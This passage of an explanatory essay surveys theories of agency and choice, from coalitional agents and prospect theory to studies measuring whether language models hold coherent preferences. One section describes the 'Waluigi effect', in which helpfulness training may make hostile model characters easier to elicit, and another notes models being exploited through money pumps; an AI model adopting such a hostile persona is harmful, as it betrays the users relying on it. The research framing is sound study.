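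Wyeth asked whether Ngo was making a claim only about structure, that coalitions are a robust way to build something that acts approximately like an agent with beliefs and goals, which Wyeth would find quite plausible. Ngo rejected this reading, arguing that nobody knows what it means for a realistic agent to act approximately like that, because the standard model of an agent with beliefs and goals can't learn new concepts. This criticism is fair, but coalitional agency doesn't yet explain how an agent forms new concepts either. Ngo agreed that his hypothesis needs much more mathematics before it becomes a theory.

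### Combining probability distributions

Some of that mathematics has since appeared. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each part as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes. As in active inference, the part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives it. They chose this utility because engineers train language models to maximise the same quantity. The whole agent combines its parts by multiplying their probabilities,

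$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1 and $Z$ rescales the total to 1. A part benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution.

For example, suppose two parts of an agent are choosing dinner, and both give pasta a probability of 90%. The first gives pizza 8% and salad 2%, and the second gives pizza 2% and salad 8%. Combining their probabilities by multiplication, with equal weights, gives pasta 91.8% and the others 4.1% each. Each part's average utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360. If they average their probabilities instead, pasta stays at 90%, the others get 5% each, and each part's average utility falls to −0.417.

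Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never help one part without harming another. Averaging amounts to picking a part at random and letting it decide, which is also what the random ballot does when nobody compromises. Multiplying can benefit every part only if there are at least three possible outcomes. For some sets of parts, no choice of weights benefits them all.

These gains depend on the odd assumption that a part on its own picks an outcome at random from its distribution instead of choosing the one it likes best. If the first part always chose pasta, its utility would be −0.105, and no combination could improve on that. In general, a part that maximised its own utility could never strictly gain by joining. The theorems therefore apply to parts that behave like a language model sampling its next word, but not to a coalition of EU maximisers, which was the first of Ngo's two starting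 points.

The formula above is also less closely related to geometric rationality than their shared use of multiplication suggests. Its logarithm is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities plus a constant, which is the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires and that Ngo had found too rigid. Garrabrant's rule instead takes each part's expected utility before multiplying, and this order makes it violate independence.

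For a scale-free theory, the results on dividing parts into smaller parts matter most. Replacing a part with smaller parts that combine to form it leaves the whole agent's distribution unchanged. But a part can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be divided into any number of different parts. So any such agent can be described as a coalition, and the description is no evidence that its parts are real.

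Their most concrete result concerns language models. Some users have noticed that after developers train a model to be helpful, it can be easier to make the model play a hostile character. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the evil counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. In the theorem, someone increases the weight of a benevolent part while the agent's overall behaviour stays almost the same. To cancel the increase, either other parts that pull in the benevolent direction must lose weight or parts that pull the opposite way must gain it. A second theorem shows that, for a small change of fixed size, bringing out the hostile part and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening the benevolent part alone.

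The first theorem is less surprising than its name suggests, because its result depends mostly on the assumption that behaviour hardly changes. But training that makes a model more helpful is supposed to change its behaviour. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such characters inside any particular model.

### How far coalitional agency has got

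Garrabrant's rule and active inference both pass the limit test, though active inference passes it too easily. In his 2024 post *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggested how a coalition might pass it. He assumed that an agent's goals bargain with a further goal of making all of them simpler and more systematic. The agent ends up with a single goal to maximise only if this further goal has unlimited bargaining power. Ngo described this limit but did not prove it, because he had no formal model of the bargaining.

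Much of the apparent progress on the shared-repair test is borrowed from other theories. Ngo's design includes logical induction and bounded inductive rationality as components, and they repair the same anomalies inside a coalition as outside it. Keeping to a fair plan is a more interesting case, because updateless and infra-Bayesian agents do something very similar for unrelated reasons. John and David, who shared a pizza and had a veto each, were also a coalition of two EU maximisers. Their vetoes left some toppings unranked, whereas the product rule would have ranked them all. The same parts can therefore produce either incomplete preferences or violations of independence, depending on the procedure that combines them. This is the best sign so far that a theory of coalitions might cover several anomalies, but it would need to explain which procedure the parts will adopt.

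That gap makes the theory fragile. Suppose two parts can each get anything from 0 to 1, but at least one must get no more than 0.5, and they can't randomise. Peitler shows that the product rule gives one part 1 and the other 0.5. The main rival, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each part the same fraction of the most it could get, which leaves both with 0.5. People accept the rival rule because the product rule can make a bargainer worse off when more options become available. In an example from *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), two bargainers get 0.7 each under the product rule, but after options are added, one gets 0.8 and the other 0.65. Both rules rest on axioms that sound reasonable, so a theory that relies on a single bargaining outcome has to defend one of the rules.

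Ngo and Wyeth could most easily settle something with the prediction test. An agent that follows Garrabrant's rule will sometimes strictly prefer a lottery to each of its prizes and pay a little to get it, which an EU maximiser with the same outcomes will never do. Researchers could also test a prediction of the Waluigi theorem if they found a way to measure the parts of a model independently of its behaviour. Nobody has reported either test on an agent that wasn't built to follow the theory.

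## What people and language models choose

Economists and psychologists have compared theories of choice with people's choices since the 1950s, and AI researchers now run similar studies on language models. These studies apply the prediction test on a much larger scale than has been done for theories of embedded or coalitional agents. They mostly concern EU maximisation as a description of real agents, not as a standard for ideal ones.

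### Allais's two choices

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a version of Allais's problem. The economist Jason Collins works through this version, which is easiest to follow if a ticket drawn at random from 100 decides the prize.

| Ticket | Bet A | Bet B | Bet C | Bet D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 66 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |
| 67 | $0 | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 |
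| 68 to 100 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $2,500 | $2,400 |

Participants chose between A and B, and separately between C and D. 82% chose B, which pays $2,400 for certain, and 83% chose C. No utility function fits both majorities. If an EU maximiser prefers B to A, then subtracting the $0.66\,u(2400)$ that both bets share leaves

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

If it prefers C to D, subtracting the shared $0.66\,u(0)$ leaves

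$$0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.34\,u(2400)$$

These contradict each other whatever numbers $u$ assigns, so even a very cautious utility function can't account for both choices. The choices violate independence because tickets 1 to 66 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

The choices don't by themselves show which part of the theory is wrong. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi traced them to incomplete preferences instead. Suppose someone has two utility functions, one satisfying the upper inequality and the other satisfying the lower. She then ranks neither A against B nor C against D, and she can pick B and C without violating independence. But she could equally pick A and D, which few people do, so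 incompleteness alone doesn't explain the majorities.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) keeps independence by including in each outcome what the person would have received from the other option. Someone who gets nothing from A has certainly missed $2,400. If C and D are separate draws, someone who gets nothing from C would probably have got nothing from D either, so she has less to regret. This explanation requires separate draws, because if one ticket decides both bets, as in the table, ticket 67 produces the same regret in both choices.

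### Prospect theory

EU maximisation also has trouble explaining how people respond to small bets. Collins describes an experiment in which researchers offered wealthy people an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Among one private bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, 71% refused.

In EU theory, the usual explanation for such caution is that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, however rich she was. The value of an extra dollar to her must then fall by at least a third with every $250 of wealth. All the money she could ever win is worth at most

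$$250 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{4}{9} + \cdots\right) = 750$$

times as much to her as her next dollar. She would therefore refuse any even-chance bet that could lose her $750, even for a prize of $1 billion. Almost nobody is that cautious.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory changes EU maximisation in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. They also weigh outcomes by distorted probabilities, giving too much weight to small chances and too little to near-certainties. In their 1992 version, with the values they estimated for a typical participant, a gain of $x$ is worth $x^{0.88}$ and a loss of $x$ is worth $-2.25\,x^{0.88}$. For gains, a probability $p$ receives the weight

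$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}$$

A 1% chance then counts as about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as about 91%.

The extra weight on losses explains why people turn down small bets, without implying that they would also turn down extremely favourable larger ones. If we ignore the distorted probabilities, a person with these values would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if she could otherwise win about $250 or more. She would also accept an even chance of losing $750 or winning $1 billion.

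The distorted probabilities account for Allais's choices. If the value of $2,400 is set at 1, Bet B is worth 1. Bet A gives a 99% chance of at least $2,400 and a 33% chance of $100 more, but the distorted probabilities make it worth only 0.92. Bets C and D are worth 0.346 and 0.339, so the theory predicts both majorities, though it favours C only slightly. This is modest support, because Kahneman and Tversky already knew about such choices when they devised the theory.

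Prospect theory passes the limit test because the agent maximises expected utility if the weights equal the true probabilities and the reference point stays fixed. But the theory doesn't determine the reference point, so a modeller must choose one for each application.

### One theory or several?

Prospect theory soon had many competitors. According to a commentary in *Science*, which the NOMIS Foundation quotes, dozens of theories had led to fragmentation and little consensus.

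John Hey and Chris Orme tested EU maximisation against rival theories in 1994. They had 80 people make 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions. They then fitted each theory to each person's choices separately, allowing for random errors. For many participants, the rival theories did not clearly improve on EU. Hey and Orme thought "EU plus noise" described behaviour reasonably well and suggested studying the noise before inventing more theories.

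Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper asked in 2010 whether people fall into distinct types. They grouped participants by their choices in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one, without assigning anyone to a group in advance. About 80% distorted probabilities in the way prospect theory describes. The other 20% treated probabilities almost exactly as stated and came close to maximising the average amount of money. Nearly every participant fitted clearly into one type or the other.

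Both types fit one formula with different settings, since undistorted probabilities are a special case of prospect theory. The difference between them therefore does not require separate models, just as two EU maximisers can have different utility functions under the same theory.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, found a stronger reason to go beyond prospect theory. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset, and paid participants according to one gamble picked at random from those they had chosen. They trained neural networks to find the best utility function rather than testing particular ones, so a poor result for EU could not come from a badly chosen function. They did the same for prospect theory, and also trained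 a network with no theoretical restrictions as a benchmark. Each network learned from about 9,000 of the pairs and then predicted choices on the rest.

| Model | What it can adjust | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| EU | One utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | One utility function and one distortion of probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | A blend of two of each, which depends on both gambles | 84.2% |
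| Unrestricted network | Everything | 84.8% |

None of the 21 other well-known theories tested beat prospect theory. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offers, which is impossible in any theory that values each gamble separately. An agent that chooses this way can violate transitivity as well as independence.

Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories captures most of this improvement. One of its utility functions treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One of its weighting functions is nearly accurate, and the other exaggerates small probabilities. A small network blends these functions according to features such as the largest and smallest prizes. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model assigns a fixed probability to people choosing the worse gamble.

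The mixture resembles a successor theory because it is a single model with EU and prospect theory as special cases. But a trained network determines the blend, and the model doesn't explain why a larger top prize should change how people treat losses. By Kitcher's standard, this is closer to two models with a switch between them. A resource-rational account might explain the switch by showing that people use each rule where it saves the most effort. Peterson and colleagues leave such an explanation to later work.

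Combining data from people who follow different theories could also produce a mixture, even if each person follows only one. Peterson and colleagues therefore adjusted their model to individual participants. The adjusted model's average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory, so differences between people probably don't account for the whole result.

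Their results also depended on how much data they used. With datasets the size of earlier ones, theories written by people usually predicted best, but the order reversed as the data grew. The 1992 version of prospect theory predicted better than the simpler version on small samples but worse on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suspect that small datasets have kept psychological theories simple, and expect future theories to be more complex. If they are right, the shortage of data has made a simple theory of human choice look more plausible than it is.

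### Centaur

In 2025 psychologists and AI researchers published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict human choices. The training data came from 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalised to new cover stories, changes to the structure of a task and entirely new kinds of task.

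This is the widest success on the prediction test so far, but it doesn't show that one theory of human choice is possible, because a single system like Centaur can predict many things without providing a common explanation for them. A large network could in principle learn a different rule for each kind of experiment and use the description to select which one to apply. Someone who knows all its parameters still doesn't know what people's choices about gambles and memory tasks have in common.

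Centaur could still help researchers find a theory, in the way that Peterson and colleagues used their unrestricted network. Where Centaur predicts much better than every existing theory, those theories must be missing a regularity. Researchers would then know where to look, but not whether one theory or several will explain what they find.

### Do larger language models have more consistent preferences?

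Language models offer a way to test the claim that capable agents approach EU maximisation. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied 23 models of different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, in both orders, and gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, which measures how noisy the model's view of it is. The model then chooses the first outcome over the second with probability

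$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability. The better this formula predicts the choices, the closer they come to following one utility function.

The fit improved and cycles became rarer as models got larger. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. The value that larger models gave a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

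These results fit the claim that capable agents approach EU maximisation, but stronger models may appear to have more coherent values only because they misread fewer of the questions. Misreading questions would make a model's answers inconsistent whatever its preferences.

As language models got larger, their choices between money now and money later also fitted hyperbolic discounting more closely. This kind of discounting, which often describes people's choices too, makes preferences inconsistent over time. For example, an agent might divide the value of a payment $n$ months away by $1 + 0.1n$. It would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in 10 months, which it values at $750. If both payments were 20 months further off, it would value them at $333 and $375 and prefer to wait. It would therefore plan to wait for the larger payment, but want to abandon that plan once the smaller one was available.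 No axiom about choices at a single moment rules this out, but people wouldn't expect it of an ideal planner.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that a utility function fits simple choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models in four subject areas, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Its subtitle nevertheless reports a "utility-behavior gap". In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. Scores were lowest for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which usually means that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the others.

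Language models look less rational in tests that cover more of the axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study that found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though fewer when models reasoned for longer. It also cites work in which researchers exploited language models through Dutch books and money pumps.

### Improving one option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and kept 100 ladders after checking them. They had models choose between every version and each of 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. They counted a model as consistent on a ladder and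 statement if it never chose the ladder's outcome less often as the outcome improved.

The average score across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and the lowest was 10.1%, for a model trained only to predict text. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

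The test is harsh on small errors, because a single dip fails the whole curve. If slips at the six steps were independent, a model that got each step right 92% of the time would pass only about 61% of curves. But the test passes flat curves, so a model that always chose the outside statement would score 100%. This matters for Opus 4.6, whose curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest figure of any configuration. So neither the average nor the ranking of models reliably measures how far they are from EU maximisation.

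Gaps in the models' preferences could also explain the failures, though Ajayi and colleagues suggest a different cause. When asked to choose between two versions on the same ladder, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time, but their choices against the outside statements were erratic. This pattern is expected of an agent with incomplete preferences, like the woman choosing between the egg and the album. The curves were least consistent for religion and personal freedom, where the options may be especially hard to compare. The experiment doesn't separate incomplete preferences from confused ones, because it forced the models to choose. For most individual choices, the models gave the same answer nearly every time, but this doesn't rule out gaps, because a model set to give its most probable answer can repeat an arbitrary choice.

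### Several rankings inside one model

Inconsistent choices might come from several consistent rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight language models compare jokes, people in a runaway-car dilemma, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. They varied the wording and order of the questions. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

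To see whether noise could explain such patterns, they tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly all the models and tasks violated the condition by more than chance would allow. This counts against a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every option, but not against Mazeika and colleagues' formula, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.1, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. Under the formula, the model chooses A over B 92% of the time but A over C only 59% of the time. A real cycle like the one involving the athlete is harder to explain, because the formula can never make all three choices in a cycle more likely than not.

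Chawla and colleagues then fitted up to five rankings to each model, assuming that it picked one at random before each answer. This usually predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, and the gains were largest for the dilemmas and half-lives. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for three of the four tasks, but about three for jokes.

The result resembles the coalitions that Ngo describes, and Chawla and colleagues call the model a "parliament of thoughts". But the extra rankings also appeared in questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. That looks like confusion about Denver rather than a part of the model with different values. Nobody has independently confirmed the rankings yet, and there is no bargaining between them. Chawla and colleagues present them only as a way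 to describe behaviour.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models to put numbers on how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function fitted the answers well. This result concerns how well models estimate somebody else's utilities, so it leaves open how consistent their own preferences are.

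### Long reasoning and scattered errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They had models released in 2025 attempt each question and programming task at least 30 times. They divided the error into bias, which comes from the model's average answer, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence".

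This share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger versions of the Qwen3 model had a lower share on easy questions but tended to have a higher share on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share for all but one model, so the rise with longer reasoning doesn't contradict the finding that switching reasoning on can make preferences more consistent.

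The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. For example, suppose one model's error consists of 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a better model's consists of 0.02 and 0.05. The better model's answers vary half as much, but its error-incoherence is 71%, against 25% for the other. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied to a critic that AI companies work hard to reduce the total error but don't try to change how it divides between bias and variance. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

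Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal. Their experiments support the claim about inconsistency better than the claim about goals. An agent with a fixed utility function would also give inconsistent answers to hard questions if it had too little time, as Ortega and Braun's agents do when thinking takes a lot of resources. To show that an agent has no stable goal, researchers would need to measure what it prefers, not just how often it misses a target they have set.

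### From choices to ideals

None of these findings refutes EU maximisation as a standard. Savage himself made Allais's choices when he first saw a version of the problem, but he later decided he had made a mistake and changed one of them. Allais accepted the same facts about what people choose, but he thought the original choices were reasonable and the theory was at fault.

People's choices after careful thought are more relevant. If people stopped violating the independence axiom once they understood it, that would suggest the violations were errors. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments for and against the axiom, and most of those who had made Allais's choices kept to them. Defenders of the axiom need to explain this result, though people can hold on to a mistake after hearing a good argument against it.

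Consistent language models would not show that the standard is right either. *Revealed Rationality* points out that a model can satisfy every axiom while having terrible beliefs and values. Developers also train these models on human text and then on human judgements, so the models' consistency may come from what developers reward rather than from a general tendency of capable agents. The improvement from longer reasoning is also hard to interpret, because the training text includes decision theory textbooks that recommend the axioms.
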